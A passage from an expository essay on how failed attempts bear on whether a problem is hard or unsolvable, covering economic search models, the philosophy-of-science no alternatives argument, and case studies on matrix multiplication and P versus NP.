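So far a hard problem has been one that takes longer. If λ_H is 0, no approach to a hard problem ever works, and S_H(K) is always 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the credence in "hard" is then

1 / [1 + S_E(K)^N]

One unit of effort raises the credence from 0.50 to 0.64 with one approach and to 0.94 with five. More effort on the same approaches never lowers it, because S_E(K) can only fall, but it levels off at 0.67 for one approach and 0.97 for five.

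The difference depends on whether a hard problem is merely slow to solve or impossible. If it is merely slow, failure that goes on for long enough means that every approach was flawed, which is as likely on a hard problem as on an easy one. If it is impossible, the attempts fail whether or not the approaches are flawed. Long failure on an easy problem still requires every approach to be flawed, so the probability of failure on an easy problem never falls below 0.5 with one approach or 0.03 with five.

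A long, narrow search eventually gives no evidence about whether a problem is slow to solve, and only limited evidence that it is impossible. The agent that gave up on its detector would have needed to fail with several unrelated ideas, or find a separate argument for impossibility, before its conclusion was reasonable.

### A new failure and an old approach

Failure on a new approach can make it more likely that an abandoned one was valid, because it suggests that the problem is hard. The effect is small in the running example. Half a unit of failed effort on the old approach lowers the credence that it is valid from 0.50 to 0.328, and one unit of failed effort on a new approach then raises that credence to 0.333.

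This does not make the old approach a faster route to a solution, because a harder problem also slows down valid approaches. Its expected rate of success, which allows for both effects, falls from 0.451 to 0.444. With these numbers, the rate falls only if the old approach received less than 0.88 units of effort, the same turning point as before, although Wu states in a footnote that it always falls. If the old approach received one unit, a unit of failure elsewhere raises the rate from 0.255 to 0.256.

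The solver's next move depends on how the old approach compares with an untried one. An untried approach is valid with probability 0.5 however hard the problem is, so nothing offsets the evidence that the problem is hard. In the example with half a unit of effort, the untried approach's expected rate of success falls by 3%, about twice as much as the old approach's. The untried approach is still better, at 0.71 against 0.44, but its lead has shrunk. If new approaches are hard to find, returning to the old one can eventually become the better choice.

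### When to persist, return or look for something new

Wu works out the best policy for a solver who incurs a fixed penalty for each new approach and prefers to succeed sooner. If the difficulty is known, the solver should give every approach the same amount of effort and never return to one they have dropped. That amount increases with the penalty and is smaller if valid approaches work quickly.

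When the difficulty is uncertain, the solver instead works on the first approach up to some threshold, brings the second up to the same level, and then divides effort equally between the two until both reach a higher threshold. A third approach is worth looking for only after that. The cycle repeats with a higher threshold each time.

In one worked example, three quarters of approaches are valid, the rates are again 2 and 1, and a new approach costs a tenth of the value of success. The solver spends 1.06 units on the first approach and the same on the second, then returns to both for a total of 0.13 more units before starting a third. Wu's formula for known difficulty gives 0.79 units per approach for an easy problem and 1.53 for a hard one. The uncertain solver's effort per approach starts between these values and rises towards the higher one as failures accumulate.

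A researcher may therefore be acting sensibly in spending longer on each new idea than on the last, or in returning to an old idea with nothing new to add.

Whether the solver ever stops looking for new approaches depends on what "hard" means. If hard problems can be solved, but only slowly, the solver never stops looking, even if they would have refused to begin a problem they knew was hard. This is because enough failure on the existing approaches brings their credence that the problem is hard back towards its starting value, and at that value a new approach was worth trying.

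If hard problems are impossible, the number of approaches has a limit. In the example where five exhausted approaches leave a credence of 0.97 in "impossible", a sixth has only a 1.5% chance of working, compared with 25% for the first. A solver who would have to pay more than 1.5% of the value of success to find a sixth approach should not look for one. (In the model, the solver then keeps working on the old approaches, but only because effort on them is free.)

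The policy also depends on who bears the cost of finding new approaches and who gains from success. Wu considers an investor who rewards success but cannot see what the solver is working on. A solver who bears the whole cost and gets a fixed share of the reward tries fewer new approaches than would be best for the solver and investor together, and the search narrows further as that share shrinks. A narrow search may therefore reflect the researchers' incentives rather than a shortage of ideas. In either case, its failure is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable than the failure of a broad search would be.

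### Models that link approaches differently

Wu's results come from the assumption that approaches share a difficulty the solver doesn't know. Two other economic models that change this assumption lead to quite different advice.

In *Dead ends*, Sadler (2021) removes the link between ideas by assuming that each is good with a known, independent probability and that good ideas succeed at a known rate. A solver who drops an idea loses time before the next one arrives. Since ten failed ideas don't change the probability that the eleventh is good, the solver drops every idea at the same level of doubt and never returns to it. Sadler acknowledges in a 2017 working paper version that researchers often return to old ideas, but suggests that a new insight usually prompts them. The model treats an idea revived this way as a new one.

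In this model, a solver loses time by giving up on an idea either too early or too late. Suppose half of all ideas are good, a good idea takes one month of work on average, and a new idea takes one month to find on average. The expected time to a solution is shortest, at 5.5 months, if the solver drops each idea that hasn't worked after a month and a half. It rises to 7.4 months if the solver drops ideas after two weeks, and to 7.1 if the solver waits four months.

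Sadler finds that larger rewards make people spend more time on each idea, whereas in Wu's model a larger share of the reward makes the solver search more broadly. The results differ because switching to a new idea takes time in Sadler's model, and a larger reward makes people less willing to accept the delay, while in Wu's it takes a fixed amount of mental effort, which a larger reward makes easier to justify. Real research involves both, so neither model alone can predict whether a big prize would broaden or narrow a field's search.

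Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, assume that at most one of many projects is the right one. Their example is the search for how malaria spreads, after Alphonse Laveran discovered the parasite in 1880. Researchers could look for it in soil, in water or in a living host. Failing to find it in soil might mean that their methods could not detect it anywhere. But if the methods worked and the parasite lived in only one place, the failure made water and living hosts more likely.

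This is the same problem as the desk with eight drawers, except that some drawers take more effort to open. If the initial probability that one of the projects will succeed is 0.8, the chance that any remaining project is the right one can rise at most fivefold, however many projects fail.

Benkert and Letina prove that a solver who begins such a search should never stop before finding the answer. If there were a last round, the solver would use it to test every project worth its cost, stopping at one that was only just worth testing. But if that round failed, the projects just beyond this one would look more promising than before, so a few of them would be worth testing too. The costs of the remaining projects rise without limit while their chances do not, so the solver tests fewer and fewer and never runs out of projects. If no project is right, the search goes on forever.

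They conclude that outsiders should be cautious about telling researchers to abandon a project, since what looks like stubbornness may be a sensible response to failure. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the amount of work in each round shrinks towards zero. If keeping a project open costs anything, such as laboratory rent, there will eventually be too little left worth testing to justify the cost.

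| Model | What links the approaches | How a failure changes untried approaches | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadler | Nothing | Not at all | Give each idea the same effort and never return |
| Wu | A common, unknown difficulty | Makes them less promising at first | Alternate between new and old approaches |
| Benkert and Letina | At most one project is right | Makes each one more promising | Keep testing new projects, but fewer each time |

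Time pressure is another reason to return to an old idea. Carnehl and Schneider (2021) study a solver with limited time, who can work on a risky first idea or look for alternatives. The solver has to find an alternative and then turn it into a solution. Completing both steps becomes less likely as time runs out, so the solver may go back to the first idea. An onlooker who sees a team return to an abandoned method should check for a deadline or a new insight before concluding that the team now thinks the problem is harder.

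### What "hard" means and what the approaches share

Both of Wu's surprising results depend on hard problems being slow to solve. A problem could also be hard because few approaches to it are valid, even if the valid ones work quickly. Suppose half of all approaches are valid on an easy problem and only a tenth on a hard one, with the same rate of success for both. Exhausting one approach then raises the credence that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.64, and exhausting five raises it to 0.95. The credence does not return to 0.50, because finding an approach flawed is now evidence that the problem is hard. For the same reason, failure on a new approach makes an abandoned one less likely to have been valid.

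Many famous problems are probably hard both because the work is slow and because valid ideas are rare. A solver who gets stuck partway through a promising calculation has some reason to suspect that the work is slow, but one who keeps finding clear reasons why each idea could never have worked has more reason to think valid ideas are rare.

Wu offers a broader version in which each approach has its own rate of success, drawn from one distribution if the problem is easy and another if it is hard. The thresholds still rise, as long as a solver who knew the problem was hard would give each approach more effort than one who knew it was easy. But this version still assumes that approaches are independent once the difficulty is known, so it leaves out dependence that comes from shared methods, such as a false assumption behind all the approaches.

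If the approaches share an assumption, their failures are much weaker evidence that the problem is hard. In the earlier example, one unit of failure on each of five approaches left the credence in "hard" at 0.72. Suppose instead that all five rely on an assumption that has a 0.8 chance of being true, and that each approach has a 0.625 chance of being valid if the assumption is true, so that its overall chance is still 0.5. The credence is then only 0.55, about the same as after one unit on a single approach, because one false assumption could explain all five failures.

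The main model also treats all new approaches as equally promising, and Wu only sketches the case where they differ. The solver starts with the most promising approach, then divides effort so that the approaches in use have equal chances of success in the next moment. Here, returning to old approaches can make sense even if the difficulty is known, because the untried ones are worse. This is probably common, since researchers tend to try their best ideas first, and it is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a return.

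### The running example with three explanations

In Wu's main example, the problem is either hard but eventually solvable or never solvable. Observers usually have to consider a third possibility, that the problem is easy. The running example can include all three, using the numbers from the earlier case that combined shared methods with unknown difficulty. Each family is workable with probability 0.5 if the problem is solvable, and an attempt in a workable family succeeds with probability 0.7 if the problem is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The initial credences are 0.4 for easy, 0.4 for hard and 0.2 for unsolvable.

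The second-to-last column gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds in a family that people have already tried, and the last column gives that chance for a new family.

| Failures so far | Easy | Hard | Unsolvable | Next attempt, old family | Next attempt, new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.071 | 0.131 |
| 10 in one family | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.125 |
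| 100 in one family | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | below 0.001 | 0.133 |
| 10 in ten families | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 100 in ten families, ten in each | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

After a hundred failures with one family of methods, "easy" and "hard" are still equally likely, as they were at the start, but "unsolvable" has become more likely relative to both. The last ninety of those failures slightly raise the chance that a new family would succeed at the first attempt. By then, the only reasonable use of further effort is to try a different family, which has almost as good a chance as the very first attempt did.

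Ten failures spread over ten families practically rule out an easy problem. An attempt in a new family is still a little more likely to succeed than one in an old family, but if it takes 14% more effort, for example because people have to learn a new technique, an old family is the better choice for the next attempt. The old families remain promising because, if the problem is hard, one failure lowers the credence that a family is workable only from 0.50 to 0.47.

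People who search broadly can therefore make the opposite mistake to the agent with the detector and reject good methods after brief tests. *SailSearch* (2026) describes a combinatorial optimisation project in which one AI agent ran experiments and another proposed ideas. The first agent repeatedly took small failed experiments as a reason to drop a whole family of approaches. A human researcher challenged this and took the evidence to the second agent, which proposed six approaches based on the design of error-correcting codes. One of them led to the project's final family of test problems.

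When the first agent again recommended giving up after small tests, the second asked it to separate the configurations it had tested from its conclusions about the larger class. *SailSearch* selected this episode from the project's own records, and nobody ran the search without the intervention, so the episode can't show how often reopening a family helps. But the same distinction is worth making after any run of failures, because the attempts may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out a family's central idea.

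## What philosophers of science say about failed searches

Scientists sometimes defend a theory by arguing that nobody has found another one that does the same job. String theory, a proposed theory of all the forces of nature, has no direct experimental support, but many physicists who work on it trust it partly for this reason. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a failed search is evidence for the theory. Much depends on whether the search failed because no alternative exists or because the searchers were unable to find one.

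### The no alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, analyse this reasoning with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The network has four variables:

- T: the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations
- Y: the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the same data and make different predictions about future experiments
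- D: the difficulty of finding an alternative, which depends on the problem but also on the scientists' ability and tools
- F: scientists have looked for an alternative and failed to find one

The number of alternatives affects both T and F, while the difficulty affects only F. No arrow connects T and F directly, because a theory of physics doesn't predict which alternatives physicists will think of.

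The argument needs five assumptions. The first is that, once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one gives no further evidence about the theory. The second is that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's difficulty. The third is that more alternatives never make failure more likely and greater difficulty never makes it less likely. The fourth is that more alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate. The fifth is that, for at least one pair of possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely.

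Under these assumptions, Dawid and colleagues prove that failure raises the probability of the theory:

P(T | F) > P(T)

To see why, write y_i for the prior probability of i alternatives and d_j for the prior probability of difficulty j. Let t_i be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and f_ij the probability of failure if the difficulty is also j. Then P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) is half the sum, over all i, k and j, of

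d_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj)

Having fewer alternatives never lowers t or f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The last assumption makes at least one term positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

As an example, suppose a theory has no alternatives with probability 0.2 and four alternatives with probability 0.8. If it has none, it is adequate with probability 0.9, not 1, because the requirements themselves could be mistaken. If it has four, it is adequate with probability 0.2. Ten groups look for an alternative, and the search is equally likely to be easy or hard. If alternatives exist, each group finds one with probability 0.35 in an easy search and 0.05 in a hard one.

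| Claim | Before the search | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| No alternatives exist | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| The theory is adequate | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| The search is hard | 0.50 | 0.76 |

### From theories to problems

Inferring that no alternative exists because none has been found is the same as inferring that a problem is unsolvable because no solution has been found, where the problem is to find an alternative. The first row of the table therefore repeats an earlier version of the running example, in which the credence that the problem is solvable was 0.55 after ten failures.

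The argument about theories then uses the number of alternatives to infer how likely the theory is to be true. This extra step weakens the conclusion, because even if we knew that the theory in the example had no alternatives, it would still have a 0.1 chance of being wrong.

The two inferences also need different assumptions. It is doubtful that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard they are to find, since a field with few possible theories may also be one where theories are hard to construct. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, proves a more general theorem that doesn't need this independence, but some restriction on how the two are related is still needed. Suppose a theory has either one alternative that is easy to find or five that are very hard to find. Failing to find any then makes it more likely that there are five, which counts against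 the theory.

This complication disappears if the only question is whether a solution exists, because failure can never favour "solvable", however difficulty and solvability are related.

### Searchers who could not have succeeded

The theorem doesn't determine how much a failed search should raise the probability of the theory. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure may do more to confirm that the problem is too hard for current science than to confirm the theory. In the example above, "the theory is adequate" and "the search is hard" both become about one and a half times as probable.

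Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives the rival explanation that perhaps the scientists were not diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives that exist. Someone who already found this plausible and thought that alternatives probably existed will learn a lot about the scientists from the failure but little about the theory.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.02 to there being no alternatives, and 0.50 to the searchers lacking an idea they would need to find one. If alternatives exist and the searchers have the idea, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. After ten failures, the probability that they lack the idea rises from 0.50 to 0.97, while the probability that no alternatives exist rises from 0.02 to 0.04.

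Wu's model has a similar ambiguity, since the approaches may be flawed and the problem may be hard, but a solver can reduce it by trying more approaches. If the limitation is the searchers, more work by the same people may not help. Dawid instead looks for evidence outside the search.

### What a field's record adds

A field's record with similar theories is evidence of whether a failed search for alternatives means that few exist. If scientists in the field have often been left with a single theory, and later experiments have usually confirmed it, they probably did not overlook many alternatives. Dawid points out that limited ability could explain why they found no alternatives, but not why their theories kept passing tests. He calls this the meta-inductive argument and concludes that the no alternatives argument carries little weight without it or other support.

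Dawid's main example of success is physicists' confidence in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles acquire mass. Physicists trusted it long before experiments detected a Higgs boson in 2012, partly because nobody had found another way to account for the data.

A field's track record can be strong evidence of how well it searches for alternative theories. Suppose that theories without known rivals pass later tests 90% of the time if the field's searches are good, and 20% of the time if the searches usually miss alternatives. If eight of ten such theories pass, the odds that the searches are good rise by a factor of about 2,600.

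But the record must include failures too. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) objects that a few successes prove little because the success rate is what matters. Oriti adds that historians would have to show that people had trusted each theory mainly because it lacked alternatives. In the same example, three successes alone would raise the odds 91-fold, but if seven failures had been left out, the full record of three successes and seven failures would lower the odds by a factor of about 23,000.

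#### Turning the record into a prior

Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the prior for a new theory on what scientists have learned about how many alternatives similar theories had, a method statisticians call empirical Bayes. They leave the details open, including one that matters a great deal when the method is applied to problems.

Suppose researchers have settled 40 problems similar to a new one, solving 32 and proving the other eight impossible. If the 40 were chosen without regard to how long they had stayed open, the record supports a prior of 0.8 that the new problem is solvable, and ten failed attempts on it should then lower that probability. But if about ten similar attempts had failed on each of the 40 before it was settled, 0.8 is already an estimate of the probability after ten failures, and lowering it again would count the same failures twice.

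The past cases also have to resemble the present one in relevant ways. Dawid admits that string theory is so much harder and less well understood than earlier theories in particle physics that their success may be only weak evidence for it. He also relies on a third argument, that string theory has turned out to explain things it was not designed to explain.

Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, finds that the record does not carry over to cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. According to Wolf, a record gives most support to a new theory when the data and the successful older theories seem to require something like it. The case for inflation instead rests mainly on its explanations of puzzles that the older theories leave open. Inflation also still has viable rivals, so a no alternatives argument would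 be premature.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, accuses the no alternatives argument of begging the question. An empiricist who thinks that only observations within a theory's subject matter can support it will not accept that a theory's probability depends on how many alternatives it has. Dawid and colleagues justify this dependence by saying that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to choose the true theory, so they are more likely to have the right one if there are few to choose from. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories at random, and that in this case they had only one to consider. Treating all possible theories as equally likely, including those nobody has thought of, would be arbitrary.

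van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. Ten theories are equally likely, and five of them imply some background claim. When scientists rule out one of the five, the background claim becomes less likely, and van Basshuysen argues that the other four should therefore become less likely too, even though they now have fewer rivals. But this calculation uses the same evidence twice. Ruling out one theory raises each of the remaining nine from 1/10 to 1/9, and the probability of the background claim falls from 1/2 to 4/9 as a result. That fall gives no further reason to lower the other four.

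The example's general point is sound, because the reason for ruling out one theory may also count against similar theories. If an experiment refutes one theory by undermining an assumption it shares with four others, those four have fewer rivals but also less support.

A record of past theories is the best answer to the empiricist. If theories without known rivals have passed tests more often than theories with many, there is some observational evidence that the number of alternatives is linked to success. The objection also applies only to inferring that a theory is true because it has few alternatives, not to inferring from failed attempts that a problem is probably unsolvable.

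### Does the argument need special priors?

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that a failed search can confirm a theory but argues that the formal result can't guarantee more than negligible confirmation. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, takes Menon to be claiming that the effect is significant only if someone adjusts the priors for the number of alternatives in an implausible way. Dawid replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field.

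In the earlier example, the size of the increase depends heavily on the prior probability that no alternatives exist. When that prior was 0.20, ten failures raised the probability of the theory from 0.34 to 0.51. If it is 0.01 and everything else stays the same, they raise it only from 0.21 to 0.22. The theorem holds in both cases, but an increase as small as the second would hardly interest a physicist.

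Menon is therefore right that the theorem alone cannot justify much confidence, and Dawid's reply works only if the field has a good track record that applies to the new theory.

### Alternatives that nobody conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws the opposite conclusion from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well, and later generations have found radically different ones that fitted it equally well. Before Einstein, for example, physicists had no serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity, though general relativity also accounts for the evidence they had. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Dellsén explains in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* that this is an induction about theorists rather than theories: theorists failed to imagine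 the alternatives in the past, so they are likely to fail again.

Dawid and Stanford both argue from past cases, but Dawid looks at recent successes in particular research fields, and Stanford at fundamental theories across the history of science. Neither choice is obviously right for a new problem. A recent record from the same field is more relevant but may contain few cases and reflect only one generation's methods, while a long record includes searches by much smaller communities of researchers.

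Dellsén (2017), in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance that a theory has an undiscovered rival depends on how scientific communities are organised and how long ago they accepted the theory, so a theory that many people have challenged for a century should get more credit than one that a few people accepted last year. Other philosophers had already suggested that modern scientific communities are less likely to miss alternatives than earlier ones were. Stanford, in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), replied that science has become less likely to produce unorthodox theories. He blames professional training and careers, peer review and the growth of large, expensive projects.

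Dellsén and Stanford can both be right. A larger community makes more attempts, which helps if its members try different ideas. If training and funding lead them to try the same ideas, much of the extra effort goes into developing those ideas further rather than trying others.

### When the searchers were trained alike

Researchers who share assumptions may find no alternative to their theory even when one exists. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, notes that many string theorists call their theory "the only game in town", and that supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival approach that Rovelli helped to develop, think the same of theirs. Each group applies its own assumptions about what a good theory must look like, so its failure to find an alternative is evidence only that none exists under those assumptions.

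Oriti adds that communities often dismiss alternatives before anyone has developed them enough for a fair comparison. A young theory with few supporters will have fewer results than an established one. If people take the lack of developed alternatives as evidence for the established theory, they have even less reason to work on the others, and the next search will be narrower still. Oriti recommends developing more alternatives, especially when experiments can't decide between them. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) agrees at least in part, arguing that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue rival programmes rather than suppress them.

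The family formula shows how much shared training weakens the evidence from failed searches. In the earlier example, a theory has either no alternatives or four. If there are four, each search has a 0.2 chance of finding one. When ten searchers work independently and all fail, the probability that no alternatives exist rises from 0.20 to 0.70. If they all had the same training, with an even chance that it excludes every workable idea, the probability rises only to 0.33, and adding more searchers with that training can never raise it above one third. The probability that the theory is adequate reaches 0.69 with independent searchers and 0.43 with shared training.

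A good record could justify more confidence in the training. Past results might suggest a 0.9 chance that the training includes a workable idea whenever alternatives exist. With the same 0.2 chance of success per search, ten failures would then raise the probability that no alternatives exist to 0.59. For unsolved problems, the most useful record would show how often people with different training solved problems that the main community had failed to solve.

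Such a record is hard to find in a field where everyone has the same training, because few outsiders have tried its problems. If the record shows no successes by outsiders, that could mean that the community misses little or that nobody else has looked. An experiment can refute a theory even if no one has thought of a better one, and so expose a blind spot that all the searchers share. An unsolved problem has no such test, so if the whole community has overlooked the necessary idea, its record will show only that the problem is still open.

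## When diminishing returns point to hardness and when to monoculture

Researchers usually publish partial results on a problem before anyone solves it, and the improvements often get smaller over time. One example is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method needs about n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices, and progress means lowering the exponent. Volker Strassen lowered it from 3 to 2.81 in 1969. Half a century later, *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) lowered the record only from 2.37287 to 2.37286, and the previous improvement was from 2.37288 to 2.37287.

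One explanation was that 2.37 was close to the best possible exponent. Another was that the laser method had reached its limit. Every record since 1986 had come from applying this method, which extracts many matrix products from a larger algebraic object, to the same family of objects. A field in which most attempts belong to one method family is a *monoculture*. A monoculture can also face a hard problem, so we distinguish the two explanations by whether other method families would do much better. Under the monoculture explanation, the usual method is exhausted but other families would do much better, while under the hardness explanation they would not.

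A flattening curve does little to distinguish a hard problem from an exhausted method. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, and it multiplies the odds between them. If a hard problem flattens the curve 95% of the time and an exhausted method 90% of the time, the ratio is 1.06 in favor of hardness.

In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger et al., 2026) lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, still using a form of the laser method. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.00001776. The same month, OpenAI used a different approach to reach 2.258 and then 2.25 (*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, 2026). That gain of 0.12 was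 nearly seven thousand times the last gain from the older family of methods. Gains had shrunk because of the method, but nobody could have learned this from the pattern of shrinking gains alone.

### First attempts from new families

A new family of methods should have a fair chance of success if the old method is to blame, but should fail like the others if the problem is hard. Suppose the first serious attempt in a new family succeeds with probability 0.2 under monoculture and 0.02 under hardness. Five new families then all fail with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33 under monoculture and 0.98⁵ = 0.90 under hardness. Their failure favours hardness by 2.8 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should now give hardness a probability of 0.73.

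Fifty more failures in the old family would be far weaker evidence, because both explanations now imply that another attempt there will almost certainly fail. If each attempt has at most a 0.001 chance of success under either explanation, the fifty failures can change the odds between the two by at most about 5%, in either direction.

In the running example, after ten failures in one family of methods, fifty more failures in that family leave the probability that the problem is solvable at 0.67. One failure in each of five new families would instead lower it to 0.40.

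A fresh success is much stronger evidence than a fresh failure. With the numbers above, it favours monoculture by 10 to 1, and it takes twelve fresh failures to outweigh it. The new matrix method was a success of this kind, though it improved a bound and did not settle the best exponent. The method, described in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026), starts from the fact that polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications of numbers. For two polynomials with ten coefficients each, we can use 19 multiplications instead of the obvious 100 by working out the product's values at 19 points and recovering its coefficients from those. The proof breaks such products into small matrix multiplications.

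### Where the attempts stop

A flaw in a shared method should stop most attempts at the same step. A hard problem may also do this if one step contains most of the difficulty, or it may stop different attempts at different steps.

Suppose a method has five steps and five groups have failed with it. If monoculture is the cause, one step is flawed and stops each group with probability 0.9, so all five stop there with probability 0.59. If the problem is hard, there is an even chance that one step stops groups just as often, and otherwise each group is equally likely to stop at any of the five. All five then stop at the same step with probability 0.30. This pattern therefore favours monoculture by 2 to 1. The ratio could not be much higher, because half of hard problems would produce the same pattern just as often.

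The conclusion reverses if the groups used unrelated methods. A flaw in one method shouldn't stop the others, so if they all get stuck at the same point, the obstacle probably lies in the problem itself. The P versus NP problem may be an example. It asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the size of the input. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues that simulation is the only known general way to deal with fast algorithms. Researchers have tried circuits, proof lengths and algebraic geometry, and he thinks all of these efforts got stuck well before they could handle every fast algorithm.

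### Partial results in other families

When the old family of methods stops advancing, other families should still be making progress if monoculture is the cause, but they should slow down too if the problem is hard. If each of three newer families would keep advancing with probability 0.7 under monoculture and 0.3 under hardness, independently of the others, seeing all three stall favours hardness by about 13 to 1.

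The new matrix method kept improving results for a while. It lowered the exponent twice and also raised a related record, the largest known k for which an n × n^k matrix can be multiplied by an n^k × n matrix in about n² operations. Amanov and colleagues report that the laser method had reached k = 0.321, and that polynomial methods raised this to 0.465 and then 0.5.

Partial results are weaker evidence if they don't bring the main goal closer. Researchers can often make progress on an easier version of a problem, whether the full problem is hard or their methods are too similar. In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow calls it the year's most important complexity result so far, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus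 NP. The proof doesn't provide a technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. An observer should therefore decide in advance which partial results would count as progress towards the goal.

### Proved barriers

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a whole class of methods will never solve a problem, and P versus NP has several of these barriers. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered algorithms with access to an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. Many proofs about computation still work when every algorithm is given the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. But the three found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no proof of this kind can settle the question. This barrier, called *relativization*, rules out most of the techniques the field had inherited from earlier work on what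 computers can do at all.

Researchers then turned to circuits, hoping to prove that some NP problems need very large ones. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most circuit arguments of the time shared a form, which they called *natural proofs*. Each used a property that is easy to test, that most functions have, and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich showed that any such property strong enough to separate P from NP could also be used to break strong cryptography, so if strong cryptography exists, no natural proof can separate P from NP.

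In the running example, a barrier has the same effect as unlimited failures in the family it covers, so it leaves the credence at 0.67. This assumes that the barrier would be equally easy to prove if the problem were unsolvable. Ten failures had already brought the credence to that level, so a barrier proved afterwards would hardly change it, but would save people an eleventh attempt.

A barrier can also show that methods that looked different belong to the same family. If ten failed circuit arguments all turn out to be natural proofs, we should count them together, so their failures are weaker evidence of hardness than they seemed.

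*On P vs. NP, Geometric Complexity Theory, Explicit Proofs* (2009) calls such barriers "local" because each one rules out only a small area of mathematics and gives almost no guidance about what to try instead. People do find ways around them. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), new specialists with new techniques have followed each barrier. *Diagonalization Without Relativization* (2026) points to a result by Ryan Williams that avoids all three known barriers, though it concerns a much weaker kind of circuit than P versus NP requires. If monoculture explained the diminishing returns, methods outside the barriers should advance quickly. On P versus NP they have advanced slowly, which favours hardness.

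Matrix multiplication shows that a barrier alone settles little about whether further progress is possible. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) established limits on the laser method. *Further limitations of the known approaches for matrix multiplication* (2017) put the limit for a standard version, with the usual objects, at an exponent of 2.3078 and proved limits on a broader class of methods. The object behind the 2020 record also had a limit of 2.3725, but researchers later reached 2.3713 by refining the analysis. Researchers then used the polynomial method to get below all these figures. In October 2026, Amanov and colleagues proved a barrier for this method too, showing that no combination of its current ingredients can improve on 2.25.

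In November, Computational Complexity reports, OpenAI proved that any procedure built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The old barrier had left plenty of room for improvement, but the new one left none for this broad class of algorithms. Unlike the old barrier, the new proof was about the problem itself. William Gasarch, the blog's other author, had expected to conclude that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for about a month. He would have been right, but the same reasoning would have wrongly suggested that 2.37 was optimal, because progress there was almost flat for years.

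### Whether new kinds of method are still appearing

Fresh attempts are possible only while there are fresh methods to try. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the statistics of unseen types to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

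number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose people have made fifteen attempts on a problem, using six families of methods with 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 attempts. Three families appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt uses a new family is 3/15, or 0.2. The counts come from an example in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, in which Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) sorted fifteen answers from a language model by meaning and put the true chance of a new meaning at 0.21.

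Such close agreement is partly luck, because the estimate can be far off when there are few observations. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n after n observations. For n = 15, the typical error in the worst case is 0.20, as large as the estimate itself. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 245 attempts, more than most problems receive.

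Predictions further ahead are even shakier. Write Φ₁ for the number of families with one attempt, Φ₂ for the number with two, and so on. The Good-Toulmin formula, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also describe, predicts how many new families will appear if people make t times as many attempts again:

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

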